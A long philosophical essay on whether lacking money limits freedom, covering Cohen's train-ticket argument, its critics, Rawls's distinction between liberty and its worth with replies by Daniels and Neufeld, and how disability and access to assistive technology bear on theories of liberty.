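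- *Formal freedom is having the rights that one ought to have, and having others respect them.* But socialists think people ought to have a right to the means as well. For them, formal freedom would then include real freedom, and there would be no contrast left.

Carter concludes that supporters of the free market care about more than formal freedom. They care about whether people interfere with each other, and they deny that freedom is the same as ability.

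Sweet replies that "formal freedom" can mean a permission that the authorities ignore, like the freedom of the press in the Soviet constitution of 1936, or one that they respect but a person can't use, like a poor American's permission to buy a house. He also thinks the phrase is useful even if free-market liberals care about other things too, because it shows that they oppose giving people a *right* to the means.

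Sweet is right that people can call a freedom "merely formal" without accusing anyone of caring only about laws. But the example of the house shows why the phrase can mislead. The law allows the poor American to buy a house, but he may not live in it without paying, and the police will remove him if he tries. Waldron makes the general point with bicycles. Though no law forbids cycling, it doesn't follow that I may ride off on the one outside the library. So the poor man has no legal permission to live in the house, rather than a permission he lacks the means to use. When his defenders call his freedom "merely formal", they concede that he has a freedom which, on Cohen's argument, he doesn't have.

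### Seats and passports

Suppose an airport turns away two passengers, one because she has no passport and the other because she has no ticket. Cohen says the airline blocks one passenger's way just as the state blocks the other's. But he points out that a government can give someone a passport without taking a freedom from anybody else, whereas giving someone a seat on an aeroplane means denying it to others, because seats are limited. Building enough planes for everyone would leave fewer resources for making other things. Those who care about freedom therefore can't call for the abolition of tickets in the same way that they can call for the abolition of passports.

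The philosopher Chris Freiman argues that any other way of sharing out scarce goods also involves interference. If shops gave sweaters to whoever was first in the queue or won a lottery, guards would have to stop people from pushing in or taking one without a winning number. In *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, Freiman adds that prices have an advantage, because the money shoppers pay funds more sweaters and attracts competitors who sell them for less. American households spent 14% of their income on clothing in 1900 and 3% in 2018. If lacking money is lacking freedom, cheaper clothing has made many poor people freer.

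Freiman also repeats Nozick's argument that capitalism restricts people less than socialism does. Under capitalism, ten bakers may pool their ovens and run a cooperative. Under socialism, a baker unhappy with the cooperative may not leave with a tenth of the equipment and hire somebody. This shows that socialism closes an option that capitalism leaves open, but not that people have more freedom overall under capitalism. The bakers needed ovens before they could pool them, and we would also have to count everything that people without property may not do.

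The political philosopher John Gray defends the same side in *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* (1998), which replies to earlier papers in which Cohen argued that private property makes workers unfree, that capitalism forces them to sell their labour, and that they are unfree as a group. The last claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that any one worker may be able to escape by starting a business, but only because most of the others don't.

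Gray calls Cohen's case formidable but flawed, and believes that capitalist institutions promote freedom best. He cites Hayek's argument that people are safer when power has several centres, and his own earlier argument that private property maximises even the liberty of people who own none. These arguments have some force, because if the only railway refuses the Glasgow woman a job, she may still find one with a shop, but if the state owns both, she may have nowhere else to apply.

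But this is a claim about how much freedom each system gives people, and it needs evidence. It doesn't support step 2, since the woman without a ticket can't travel in either system. Cohen said he had not shown capitalism to be worse than other systems, even for freedom. So even if Gray is right that capitalism leaves the poor freer than any alternative, the argument from 1 to 5 would still fail.

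### Adding up what money allows

To compare societies or policies, we need a way to measure how much freedom money gives people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how much a person can buy is a very reliable sign of how far other people will stop her if she tries to do things. Carter's proposal to count combinations of actions suits this task well, since Cohen had already described a sum of money as a choice between such combinations.

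Counting combinations also covers thieves whom the police catch only afterwards, an advantage over Cohen's argument, which assumes perfect law enforcement. It covers gifts too. A woman who has to beg the conductor for a free ride to Glasgow can make the journey, but she can't both make it and avoid begging.

However, counting combinations doesn't automatically support giving money to the poor. Suppose a shop sells a hundred different things at £10 each. A person with no money has one option, which is to buy nothing. With £10 she has 101 options, and with £20 she has 5,051, because she can also buy any of 4,950 different pairs. If £10 is moved from someone who has £20 to someone who has nothing, the first person drops from 5,051 options to 101, the second rises from one to 101, and their total falls from 5,052 to 202. If the aim were only to maximise the number of combinations, we should leave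 the money where it was.

Hardly anyone would find this persuasive. Being able to buy any two of a hundred things does not seem fifty times better than being able to buy any one of them, and the change from nothing to something surely matters most. But to say so, we have to give some options more weight than others, or care about how freedom is distributed as well as how much of it there is. Cohen wanted a much more equal distribution of freedom, but his argument about the train does not show that equality is better.

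### What follows for policy

If Cohen is right about step 2, people can no longer argue that relieving poverty has nothing to do with protecting freedom. It doesn't follow that governments should tax the rich more or replace markets, or that the poor have a right to any particular income. His opponents may still oppose welfare payments because they think that people deserve what they earn or that payments discourage work. Cohen admitted that his argument would not convert committed libertarians, but he hoped to reach people drawn to the right because it seemed to defend liberty.

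Some who accept the link between money and freedom still favour markets. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella 2021), Carter says that right-wing libertarians confuse promoting freedom with enforcing existing property rights. He sympathises with left-libertarians, who keep markets and private property but want everyone to start with a fair share. Gardner (2021), in *Rescuing Freedom*, agrees with Cohen about money but looks to Milton Friedman for a solution. Freiman notes that a capitalist state could pay everyone a basic income without taking over any factories.

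Homelessness calls for more specific remedies. A city can make homeless people freer by repealing a ban on sleeping in parks, which costs far less than giving everyone train tickets. Waldron says that building public lavatories would also increase people's freedom, not only their welfare. The LPE Project's *What Is the Relationship Between Homelessness and the Law?* goes further and argues that the system of property creates homelessness and therefore has to solve it.

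For larger programmes, the main change is in how we describe people's gains and losses. Berlin praised Roosevelt's New Deal as a "constructive compromise between individual liberty and economic security", which implies that Americans gave up some liberty for security. Cohen says that some wealthy people may have lost liberty, but that poorer people gained it, because fewer doors were closed to them once they had money. Deciding whether liberty increased overall would require some way of weighing one person's freedom against another's. If a government taxes a rich man to pay the Glasgow woman's fare, he is no longer free to spend that money and she is now free to make the journey. He can still object that the tax is unjust, but if he objects that it reduces freedom, he has to explain why his loss should count and her gain should not.

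## Rawls on equal liberty and its unequal worth

John Rawls would have said that taxing the rich man to pay the Glasgow woman's fare changes how much use the two can make of their equal basic liberties, but not the liberties themselves. He drew this distinction in section 32 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he noted that poverty, ignorance and a general lack of means are "sometimes counted among the constraints definitive of liberty". He preferred to say that they affect the *worth of liberty*, meaning the value of a person's rights to her.

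Rawls introduced the distinction between liberty and its worth after saying that he wanted to avoid the quarrel over the meaning of freedom. He adopted MacCallum's formula, which allows almost anything to count as an obstacle, but discussed mainly legal and constitutional obstacles. For Rawls, a person has a liberty when the law permits her to act or not as she chooses and obliges others, including the government, not to interfere. This is more than formal freedom, because it includes protection. Thugs who keep a woman away from her church interfere with her liberty of conscience. If she can't afford the bus to church, she still has that liberty, but it is worth less to her.

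Berlin had already separated liberty from the conditions for using it. Rawls went further by giving each its own principle of justice.

### How the two principles divide the work

Rawls asks which principles people would agree on in an *original position*, an imagined meeting whose members each represent a citizen without knowing that citizen's wealth, talents or religion. He argues that they would choose two principles. The first, the *liberty principle*, gives everybody the same basic liberties, such as freedom of thought, liberty of conscience, freedom of association and the right to vote and stand for office. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Rawls calls this last condition the *difference principle*.

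The liberty principle has *lexical priority*, which means that a society must satisfy it completely before turning to the other principle. No gain in income can justify taking away somebody's basic liberty. Davenport (1996) points out in *A Critique of Rawls's Arguments for the Lexical Priority of Liberties* that this ordering also puts having a liberty ahead of being able to use it.

Suppose that Nora and Paul live in a country where the law gives everyone the same right to speak and publish. Rawls would estimate what this right is worth to each of them from their *primary goods*, things like income, wealth and positions of authority that are useful whatever a person's aims are. To keep it simple, let one number stand for each person's means, and suppose that the country could organise its economy in three ways:

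| Economy | Nora's means | Paul's means |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate inequality | 30 | 90 |
| Large inequality | 25 | 200 |

Nora and Paul have the same right to speak in all three economies, so the liberty principle favours none of them. The difference principle favours moderate inequality, because it gives the worse-off person the most, 30. Nora can then afford to print leaflets, while Paul can afford to run a magazine. In *Liberty and justice*, Bader says that in such cases everyone is free to perform the same type of action, but the type covers fewer particular actions for people with fewer resources.

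Rawls says that the lesser worth of Nora's liberty is "compensated for", meaning that she would have even less to use her liberty with in either of the other economies, not that anybody pays her for Paul's advantage. The basic institutions of a just society should therefore make the equal liberties worth as much as possible to those who have least.

A fourth economy would raise Nora's means to 40, but only if employees like her lost the right to criticise their employers in print. The difference principle taken alone would favour it, but the liberty principle rules it out. Rawls allows compensation for a lesser *worth* of liberty but not for a lesser *liberty*, and he warns against confusing the two.

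An ability theorist could accept all these figures and say that Paul has more freedom than Nora. Rawls acknowledged this in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, a 1981 lecture that became Lecture VIII of his *Political Liberalism* (1993). He called the distinction between liberty and its worth "merely a definition" that settles no substantive question, and he regretted that the paragraph in *A Theory of Justice* could suggest otherwise.

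### Why politics is an exception

In the lecture, Rawls takes up an objection he associates with radical democrats and socialists. Even if everyone has the same rights, they say, the rich can control legislation to their own advantage, so the equal liberties are merely formal. Rawls replies by adding to the liberty principle a guarantee that the political liberties, and only these, have their *fair value*. This means they must be worth roughly the same to all citizens, whatever their wealth or position, so that everyone has a fair opportunity to hold office and influence political decisions.

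The political liberties are special partly because politics has what Rawls calls limited space. Suppose Nora and Paul are running against each other in an election, and the only radio station sells an hour of airtime. Each spends the same share of their money, and the station divides the hour in proportion to what they pay. If each has 20 units of money, each gets 30 minutes. Under moderate inequality, Nora has 30 units and Paul has 90, so she gets 15 minutes and he gets 45. Although she has more money than under equality, she gets half as much airtime. By contrast, she can do more with her freedom of worship when she has 30 units than when she has 20, whatever Paul has.

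The other reason is that politics decides the laws that regulate everything else. If the rich control politics, just institutions are unlikely to last. Rawls does not claim that taking part in politics is the highest good. He expects most citizens of a large modern state to care more about their other liberties.

Rawls leaves the practical arrangements open, but suggests that society should pay much of the cost of elections and keep political parties independent of concentrated private wealth and, under socialism, of government control. In the example, the station could give each candidate half an hour free. Nora would then keep her 30 units of means and have as much airtime as Paul.

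Why not guarantee the equal worth of all the basic liberties? Rawls considers three things that this could mean:

- Everyone gets an equal share of all primary goods. He calls this irrational, because it ignores efficiency and the needs of social organisation. In the example, it would take Nora from 30 back to 20.
- Everyone gets a certain fixed bundle of primary goods. He calls this superfluous, because the difference principle already gives the worst-off as much as possible.
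- People get resources according to what their most important aims require. He calls this socially divisive. Somebody whose religion demands distant pilgrimages or magnificent cathedrals would receive more than somebody whose religion asks for little, and citizens would quarrel bitterly over it.

The objection to equal shares is persuasive if inequality really does leave the worst-off with more. The objection to a fixed bundle is weaker. Rawls would put the basic liberties in the constitution but leave the difference principle to the legislature, which Davenport finds strange. If the legislature failed to apply the principle, a constitutional right to a minimum would protect the people the legislature had neglected.

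The objection about pilgrimages does not apply to every way of adjusting resources to persons. A woman who needs a wheelchair to reach her church needs more than her neighbours to do the same thing, but not because her religion is expensive. Sen made this point about people who have the same goods but differ in what they can do with them. Van Isaak (1994) argues similarly, in *Extending Rawls's "Basic Structure"*, that the index of primary goods will miss important inequalities unless the people it groups together are about equally able to use what they have.

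### Daniels's argument for equal worth

Rawls credited the American philosopher Norman Daniels with raising the problem that fair value was meant to solve. In *Equal Liberty and Unequal Worth of Liberty* (1975), Daniels questioned why economic obstacles should not count as limits on liberty itself. As Van Isaak reconstructs the argument, Rawls cannot reply that nobody in particular creates these obstacles, because his whole theory assumes that we can identify the effects of our economic institutions and change the institutions if those effects are unjust.

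Daniels then turned Rawls's own reasoning against him:

1. The parties in the original position choose equal liberty because they do not know whose interests they represent and will not gamble with those interests.
2. A liberty helps a person protect her interests only if she can make use of it.
3. So the parties' reasons for choosing equal liberty are at least as good reasons for choosing equal worth of liberty.
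4. If the reasons for one principle are as good as the reasons for another, it is just as rational to choose it.
5. So it is at least as rational for the parties to choose equal worth.
6. The difference principle permits inequalities of wealth that make the worth of liberty unequal.
7. So the parties have reason to choose a principle that may conflict with the difference principle.

Rawls's argument for liberty of conscience shows why steps 1 to 3 are tempting. The parties do not know whether the citizens they represent will belong to a religious majority or minority. Rawls says that if they allowed the majority to persecute the others, they would not be taking their citizens' convictions seriously. But a believer may also be unable to practise her religion because she can't afford to stop work on the holy day. It would be odd for a representative who takes her convictions seriously to care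 only about the law.

Step 3 nevertheless moves too quickly from worth to *equal* worth. A representative who does not know whether he is acting for Nora or Paul, and who refuses to gamble, should prefer 30 and 90 to 20 and 20, because the worse-off person gets 30 instead of 20. His caution supports the highest possible minimum, which is the aim of the difference principle. It supports equality only if one person's gain is another's loss. For example, if two candidates share a fixed hour of airtime, the most we can guarantee each is half an hour.

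The same cautious reasoning therefore leads to roughly equal worth for the political liberties and unequal worth for most of the others, as Rawls concluded in the lecture. Van Isaak notices the same difference between the liberties. Allowing inequality can make liberty of conscience worth more to the worst-off, but political influence is relative, so one group can gain it only if another loses some.

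Rawls's reply works only if a society can secure fair value, and Van Isaak doubts that any society can insulate politics from large differences in wealth. Free airtime would help Nora in one election, but Paul could still buy the station or pay people to lobby the winner. If we can't keep wealth out of politics, we have to limit inequalities of wealth. Rawls admitted that the inequalities permitted by the difference principle might be too large to preserve fair value. Since the liberty principle takes priority, the country would then have to choose a more equal economy, even if Nora ended up with 28 instead of 30.

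This is a drawback of Rawls's theory but not a contradiction in it. Van Isaak thinks the reply fails if Rawls meant to show that justice is compatible with capitalism, but Rawls did not need to show that. Rawls later concluded that even a capitalist welfare state with generous benefits fails to secure fair value, because it lets a small class own most of the productive property. He thought a just society would either spread that property widely or adopt a democratic form of socialism with markets. Daniels had suggested that taking the worth of liberty seriously might require a different economic system, and Rawls came to agree about the political liberties.

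Daniels's argument still challenges the *priority* of liberty. If the parties care how useful their liberties are, it is unclear why they would never accept slightly less liberty in exchange for much greater means. Nora might think that 40 units and a ban on criticising her employer would serve her better than 30 units and a right to publish that she can hardly afford to use.

One of Rawls's answers is that people regard their religious and moral obligations as binding absolutely, so they won't give up the freedom to fulfil them for the sake of wealth. But this reason also applies to the means they need to fulfil them. His argument from self-respect is better. When citizens publicly guarantee each other the same basic liberties, they show that they regard one another as trustworthy equals. A ban that applied to Nora but not to Paul would publicly mark her as counting for less, much as Cohen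 thought a ban on his visiting Australia would insult him.

Bader, like Huseynli, distinguishes valuing liberty for the good it does people from valuing it as something we owe them. On the second view, silencing Nora is wrong no matter how little she could have published, so it makes sense to refuse the exchange.

But Rawls adds that the difference principle and fair value also support self-respect, so it does not depend on equal rights alone. Davenport argues that even Rawls's later case for the priority of liberty depends on assuming that the difference principle will keep differences in the worth of liberty under control. He thinks it may not, and that those differences could grow as the basic liberties become more extensive. If the differences grew very large, Nora's equal right to publish would be a poor sign that others regarded her as an equal.

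### Fear and impossibility

Cohen attacked the definition itself in the essay in which he argued that money removes interference. He thought Rawls had been inconsistent in *A Theory of Justice*. Some pages after the passage on worth, Rawls says that laws should be clear because people can't tell what they are at liberty to do under a vague statute, and their liberty is "restricted by reasonable fear of its exercise". Cohen found it hard to see why fear of using a liberty should restrict the liberty itself when poverty, which can make using it impossible, does not.

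Suppose Nora's country passes a vague law against "insulting public officials", so she decides not to publish a leaflet about the mayor, although she could have printed it and perhaps nobody would have prosecuted her. According to Rawls, the law has restricted her liberty. If there were no such law but she had no money to print the leaflet, he would say she was fully at liberty to publish it.

Rawls could answer that vague rules and poverty are different kinds of obstacle because they have different sources. He takes liberties to consist of legal rules, so when the rules are vague, the liberty is unclear too. Nora's poverty isn't a defect in the rules about speech. This answer seems right for ignorance and illness, which no law imposes. It is less convincing for poverty, because the rules of property would keep Nora out of a hall she couldn't afford to hire, as they keep the Glasgow woman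 off the train.

Rawls might reply that freedom of speech never included the use of other people's halls. He says something similar about the rules of debate, which limit when each person may speak but make discussion worthwhile for everyone. Property rules would then help define the liberty, and Nora and Paul would have the same liberty. This reply is consistent, but it makes their liberty equal by excluding from "liberty" what the law lets only Paul do.

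Rawls called the distinction merely a definition, which Cohen took to mean that it settles no question about what governments *ought* to do. Cohen thought Rawls was still claiming that poverty leaves liberty untouched, and that this claim was false. He also rejected the suggestion that the passage concerns only political liberty and leaves open whether poverty restricts other liberties.

### Money and the moral powers

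Even if Cohen's claim is true, it does not by itself undermine the priority of liberty. Rawls gives priority to a short list of basic liberties, not to freedom from interference in general, and the freedom to ride to Glasgow is not on the list. Neufeld (2017) argues in *Freedom, money and justice as fairness* that if we consider what the basic liberties are for, we can rebuild Cohen's argument so that it does threaten Rawls's view.

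In the 1981 lecture, Rawls justifies the basic liberties by what he calls the two *moral powers* of citizens. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which lets people understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which lets them form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. Citizens need the basic liberties in order to develop these powers and use them fully. The rebuilt argument goes roughly like this:

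1. The parties give the basic liberties priority because citizens need them to exercise their moral powers.
2. Money often removes legally enforced constraints on what citizens can do, including constraints on exercising those powers.
3. So the distribution of money shapes citizens' freedom to exercise their moral powers, as the basic liberties do.
4. It is then unclear why the liberty principle should have absolute priority over the difference principle, which governs the distribution of money.

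Suppose a woman begins to doubt the religion she grew up in. The law allows her to leave it, read whatever she likes and join another. But she works two jobs to pay the rent and can't afford the college where she would like to study. Liberty of conscience protects her from persecution, but she also needs time and money to think the question through.

Neufeld accepts Cohen's point about money but defends the priority of liberty in another way. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls mentioned a principle that would come before the liberty principle and require society to meet citizens' basic needs, at least to the extent necessary for them to understand their rights and use them fruitfully. Neufeld gives this principle lexical priority over the liberty principle and adds a right to adequate *discretionary time*. The woman with two jobs would therefore have a claim to time as well as to food and shelter,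 and this claim would rank above the basic liberties.

The parties now have to rank liberty only above additional means, because everyone will already have enough means to use their liberty. That ranking is much easier to defend, since Rawls says the scheme of basic liberties aims at the adequate development and the full and informed exercise of the moral powers. It does not aim to maximise that exercise or anything else. Once the woman has the time and money to reconsider her religion, a higher income may help her in many ways but will probably add little to her capacity to decide what to believe, whereas losing her liberty of conscience would badly damage that capacity.

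It is hard to say how high the minimum should be. If it is low, the woman may still be unable to study, and Cohen's problem returns. If it is high, meeting it may use up most of the resources the difference principle was supposed to distribute. The right amount will also vary from person to person, since someone who spends hours each day on medical treatment needs more help than others to have the same free time.

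Neufeld concludes that Rawls chose his terms badly. It is misleading to say that only the liberty principle is about liberty, because the basic needs principle and the difference principle also shape citizens' freedom to exercise their moral powers. A follower of Rawls who accepts this can agree with Cohen that the Glasgow woman is less free because she lacks the train fare, and still hold that no government may take away her vote in return for a ticket.

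## Disability, assistive technology and freedom

Rawls worked out his principles for citizens who all have enough physical and mental capacity to be "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". *A Life of One's Own* (De Wispelaere and Casassas 2014) quotes this assumption to show how philosophers of justice have put disability aside. Disabled people appear throughout the dispute over liberty, but as examples. Berlin mentions a blind man who cannot read, Cohen a paralysed man who cannot cross a square, and Garnett a man without legs who cannot dance the bolero. Each writer assumes that the man's body explains what he cannot do, though it is often only part of the explanation.

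### Impairment and disability

An *impairment* is a feature of a person's body or mind, such as a damaged spinal cord or poor hearing. Many people use "disability" to mean the same thing, which fits what scholars call the *medical model*. The American political theorist Nancy Hirschmann (2012), in *Feminist Thoughts on Freedom and Rights*, describes the medical model as the dominant view since the Enlightenment. On this view, disability is an individual's problem caused by a flawed body. The body has to adapt to its surroundings, and other people should respond with a cure or pity.

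The *social model*, which grew out of the disability rights movement, defines disability differently, as the exclusion that results when a society builds and organises itself for some bodies and not for others. De Wispelaere and Casassas give the example of a paraplegic person, whose movements depend both on her legs and on whether a building has stairs or corridors too narrow for a wheelchair. On this model, her impairment is the same in every building, but she is disabled only in those with such barriers.

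The social model matters to the dispute over liberty because it changes where many obstacles seem to come from. Berlin's blind man cannot see a printed page, but he could read the same book in Braille or have a computer read it aloud. If his library stocks only print, his inability to read its books results partly from publishers' and librarians' decisions. That inability looked like a fact of nature because Berlin described the action as "reading" rather than "seeing print".

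Even a strict negative theorist must accept that some barriers to disabled people make them unfree. Suppose a town council builds a hall on a level field that a wheelchair user, Leila, used to cross every day. The hall has five steps and no ramp. On Steiner's and Kramer's accounts, the builders have made Leila unfree to go where she used to go, whether or not they meant to keep her out, because steps that people built now make it physically impossible.

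They can concede less about the meetings inside the hall. If the builders had done nothing, there would be no meetings for Leila to attend, and leaving out a ramp looks like an omission, which Steiner and Kramer do not count as a source of unfreedom. But the builders also put the door at the top of five steps. Whether this stops her from attending depends on what we compare it with. She has lost the meetings if we compare it with the same hall with its door at ground level, but not if we compare it with an empty field. The first comparison seems better if the council was going to build a hall anyway, but the causal test gives no reason to choose it.

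Hirschmann discusses the same example in *Disability and Positive Liberty* (2021), a chapter in a book that Christman edited. She allows that one could describe disabled people's situation in terms of negative liberty, since physical, legal and attitudinal barriers stop them from doing things they want to do. But she thinks we have already moved towards positive liberty when we see stairs as a barrier rather than as a natural feature that nobody is responsible for.

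Negative theorists of liberty disagree about whether steps make a wheelchair user unfree. Hayek counts only coercion as a restriction on freedom, and whoever designed the steps probably never thought about wheelchairs, so he would find no unfreedom here. Kramer and Oppenheim also count obstacles that nobody intended, so they can recognise the steps as a restriction without appealing to self-mastery. To see stairs as a barrier, we have to notice that people chose to build them. This concerns the source of the obstacle, so it fits easily into a negative view.

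### Four ways to miss a meeting

Now suppose that Leila wants to speak at a council meeting, and consider four things that might keep her away:

- The hall has steps and no ramp.
- Her brother has taken her wheelchair.
- She has no wheelchair and cannot afford the one in the shop.
- A muscle disease has left her too weak to sit up, and no chair, brace or treatment helps.

The main views give these verdicts:

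| What keeps Leila away | Only other people's actions count (Steiner, Kramer) | Responsibility (Miller) | Non-domination (Pettit) | Freedom as ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and no ramp | Unfree, if we compare the hall with one that has a level entrance | Unfree, if the builders were negligent or someone had a duty to add a ramp | Unfree, if the council can ignore her interests | Unfree |
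| Wheelchair taken away | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| Wheelchair too expensive | Unfree, if Cohen is right about money | Unfree, if Cohen is right about money | Unfree, if she has to depend on somebody's favour | Unfree |
| No aid exists | Free (Steiner) or neither (Kramer) | Not unfree | Not unfree | Unfree |

Everyone agrees that Leila's brother makes her unfree by stealing her wheelchair, but the case is harder for the separation of liberty and power than it looks. By the letter of Hobbes's definition, she has lost power but kept her liberty, because her brother took away her means of moving and put no external impediment in her way. Berlin can say that her brother stops her from doing what she could otherwise do, but she could otherwise do it only because somebody had designed, made and supplied a wheelchair. If taking the chair makes her unfree, then the abilities that liberty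 protects already include what people can do with equipment, and we cannot say that it is really her legs that keep her at home.

The verdicts on the expensive wheelchair in the first two columns rely on Cohen's argument about the price of a train ticket. Someone who thinks Leila is unfree when her brother takes her own wheelchair will find it hard to deny that she is also unfree when a shopkeeper, even rightfully, keeps her from using one she doesn't own.

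The four views disagree most about the last case. Only the ability theorist says that the disease itself makes Leila unfree, and the social model cannot help her. De Wispelaere and Casassas write that a theory concerned with what people do to each other covers "the full range of disability considerations", because human agency or a purposeful lack of it shapes the social structure. This claim is too strong, because weakness, pain and exhaustion would remain in the best-designed town, and no town can yet be designed to make getting about as easy for someone who cannot sit up for a minute as it is for anyone else.

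### Who goes without

An *assistive product* is anything that helps a person to move, see, hear, communicate, think or look after herself, from a white cane to captioning software. The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Assistive technology* (2024) says that more than 2.5 billion people need at least one, and that an ageing population will raise the number to about 3.5 billion by 2050. WHO and UNICEF's *Global report on assistive technology* (2022) estimates that nearly a billion people who need these products cannot get them. Access ranges from as low as 3% of those in need in some low-income countries to 90% in some high-income countries. About 80 million people need a wheelchair, but only 5% to 35% of them have one, depending on where they live, so at least 52 million must lack one.

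The reasons people go without assistive technology matter to the philosophical question because the main theories treat them differently. One reason is price. UN News' *Assistive technology*, a summary of the joint report, says that around two thirds of users paid out of their own pockets, while others relied on family and friends. If Cohen is right, those who cannot pay face interference, so a strict negative theorist must count them as unfree.

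Another reason is that too few of the products are made. WHO says that 1.5 billion people have hearing loss and that factories make fewer than a tenth of the hearing aids needed. Even if shops gave away all their stock, most people who need a hearing aid would still have none, and no seller would be stopping them from getting one. Steiner and Kramer would call this mere inability, while Miller would ask whether anyone had a duty to make more.

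A shortage of trained people also affects those who have the product. As allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) points out, a hearing aid may do little good if nobody has assessed the user and fitted it, and a badly fitting wheelchair may not give anyone much mobility. A count of wheelchairs therefore overstates what people can do, for the same reason that Sen looked beyond goods to what each person can do with them. WHO says that early hearing aids help children learn language and that suitable wheelchairs make it easier to get to school and work. But it does not quantify how much more their users can do, which is what an ability theorist would most like to know.

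### When somebody invents an aid

Suppose an engineer finds a way to make a brace that would let Leila sit up despite her muscle disease. Does her inability then become an unfreedom?

An ability theorist will say, as in the case of insulin, that Leila was unfree to attend the meeting before the invention and remains unfree until she has a brace that works.

On a strict negative view, the answer depends on what happens to the brace:

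- If the engineer never gets round to making one, nobody is preventing Leila from using it, and she is merely unable to sit up.
- If he makes a hundred and sells them at a price she can't pay, his staff will stop her from taking one, so she has become unfree to use it.
- If he takes out a patent and another manufacturer would have sold her a cheap copy, the courts that stop the manufacturer also stop her from buying it.

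On the strict view, then, an engineer who doesn't bother to build the brace takes away none of Leila's freedom, while one who builds it and charges too much makes her unfree. This is strange, because the second engineer at least gives her a chance of getting a brace one day. A strict theorist can reply, as Kramer could about the man in the cave, that unfreedom is not the only thing worth preventing. But then the theory's list of unfreedoms is a poor guide to who has the strongest complaint.

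Miller's test fits the case better, because an obligation to supply the brace is more plausible when braces are cheap and plentiful than when only one prototype exists. But it is hard to say at what point the obligation begins.

On 2 September 2026 the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on access to assistive technology, without a vote. ATscale's *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on access to assistive technology* (2026), a press release from a partnership that campaigns for wider access, reports that Saima Saleem, a visually impaired Pakistani diplomat who uses such technology herself, drafted and negotiated the text. In it, the Assembly asks states to build assistive products into their health, education, labour and social protection systems and to train people to fit and maintain them. Humanity & Inclusion's *A United Nations resolution to change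 the lives of 2.5 billion people* notes that the resolution is not legally binding.

Miller's test concerns moral obligations, so the resolution's lack of legal force does not settle the matter. Governments that agreed to it can hardly deny that we have at least a minimally plausible reason to expect their help, as Kristjánsson requires. Still, the resolution addresses states in general and does not specify which government, hospital or taxpayer owes Leila a brace. States also disagreed about the terms. EEAS's *EU Explanation of Position* (2026) records that the European Union joined the consensus but regretted the weaker wording on universal health coverage, and insisted that firms and countries transfer technology only voluntarily and on agreed terms. If a manufacturer may refuse to share a design, and courts will stop anyone who copies it, part of the shortage comes from enforced rules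 and not just from a failure to help.

Inventions can also take abilities away, by changing what everybody else assumes. Once most short-sighted people in a country have glasses, officials can print road signs and forms in smaller letters. A short-sighted woman who cannot get glasses will then be able to read less than she could before they existed. An ability theorist would say she has become less free, and a strict negative theorist would have to agree, at least about the signs that officials replaced with ones in smaller letters. The social model would lead us to expect this, because designers who plan for a typical user create new obstacles for everyone else whenever the typical user changes.

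### The locked bedroom

In *Redefining liberty*, a student essay in the Journal of Medical Ethics, Zahra Ladan (2020) argues that if an impairment reduces a person's liberty, other people can restore some of it by interfering with her. Ladan starts from Steiner's remark that a person is as unfree as possible when somebody else controls his voluntary nervous system, so that he cannot do anything with his body. She asks why it should matter that somebody else is in control, since a man who has lost the use of his body through illness can do no more than Steiner's victim can. She concludes that anything that makes it impossible for a person to act as he wishes restricts his liberty, and that disabled people therefore have a "lower baseline liberty" than others.

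Ladan criticizes Lady Hale's 2014 judgment in the British Supreme Court case *Cheshire West*. Lady Hale held that being deprived of liberty must mean the same for everyone, whether or not they have disabilities. She reasoned that if she had to live in a particular place under constant monitoring, could go out only under close supervision and could not move away without permission, she would be deprived of her liberty, so a disabled person in the same position must be too. Lord Kerr agreed and added that a person's lack of capacity does not diminish their liberty.

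Ladan prefers the approach of Lord Justice Munby, whose reasoning the Supreme Court rejected. Munby had earlier decided a case about a child and a young person with Smith-Magenis syndrome, a genetic condition that can cause aggression, self-injury and severely disturbed sleep. Their parents locked their bedroom doors at night to keep them safe. Munby found that this did not deprive the young person of her liberty, and he praised her lawyer's argument that her parents were "giving to her, not taking away".

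Ladan's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Whatever makes it impossible for a person to act as she wishes restricts her liberty.
2. Impairments do this, so disabled people have less liberty to begin with.
3. Someone who interferes with a disabled person in order to help her act as she wishes increases her liberty.
4. So interference of this kind does not deprive her of liberty.

Steps 1 and 2 state a version of freedom as ability, and step 3 is plausible too. A carer who lifts Leila into her chair without waiting to be asked may be interfering with her, but as a result she can go out. The locked bedroom, however, does not fit step 3. If the young woman wants to leave her room at night, the lock makes that impossible, so by step 1 it restricts her liberty. It may also prevent an injury that would have restricted her much more, which is a good reason for the lock, but she has still lost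 some freedom. Ladan quotes Berlin's remark that "to curtail freedom is not to provide it", and answers that it has merit for whole societies but not for disabled people. She does not explain why disabled people should be an exception.

An ability theorist can therefore agree with Lady Hale about locked doors. Like anyone else, the young woman is able to walk out of her room until somebody locks it. Defining freedom as ability adds ways for a disabled person to be unfree without removing any of the old ones.

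Lady Hale's rule also allows that the parents may be right, because European human rights law permits a state to deprive someone of liberty on certain grounds if it follows a proper procedure. Calling the arrangement a deprivation of liberty means that somebody has to justify it, much as Miller said of obstacles in general. That requirement matters especially to people who cannot easily complain about how others treat them. Ladan thinks that recognising disabled people's lower liberty would highlight an injustice and push governments to do more for them. It might, but a court that starts from a lower baseline can also conclude, as Munby did, that a restriction takes no liberty from a person whose condition already restricts her.

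### Depending on a favour

Suppose that Leila either has a legal right to her wheelchair or borrows it from her brother, who can take it back whenever he likes. If he never does, she can go to the same places in both cases, but republicans will say that she is unfree in the second, like the woman whose neighbour keeps a key to her door.

De Wispelaere and Casassas have this kind of unfreedom in mind. They think that lacking an option is unfortunate, but that a person is unfree only if somebody else's actual or possible interference closes the option. They use Pettit's terms to distinguish two dangers. *Dominium* is the unchecked power of private people and groups, such as an employer who assumes that a disabled applicant will be less productive. *Imperium* is the unchecked power of the state, such as that of an official who could withdraw Leila's chair without hearing her side. They also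 mention critics of the Americans with Disabilities Act, who complain that disabled people had to prove that the law covered them before they could use it, and that courts interpreted the categories narrowly.

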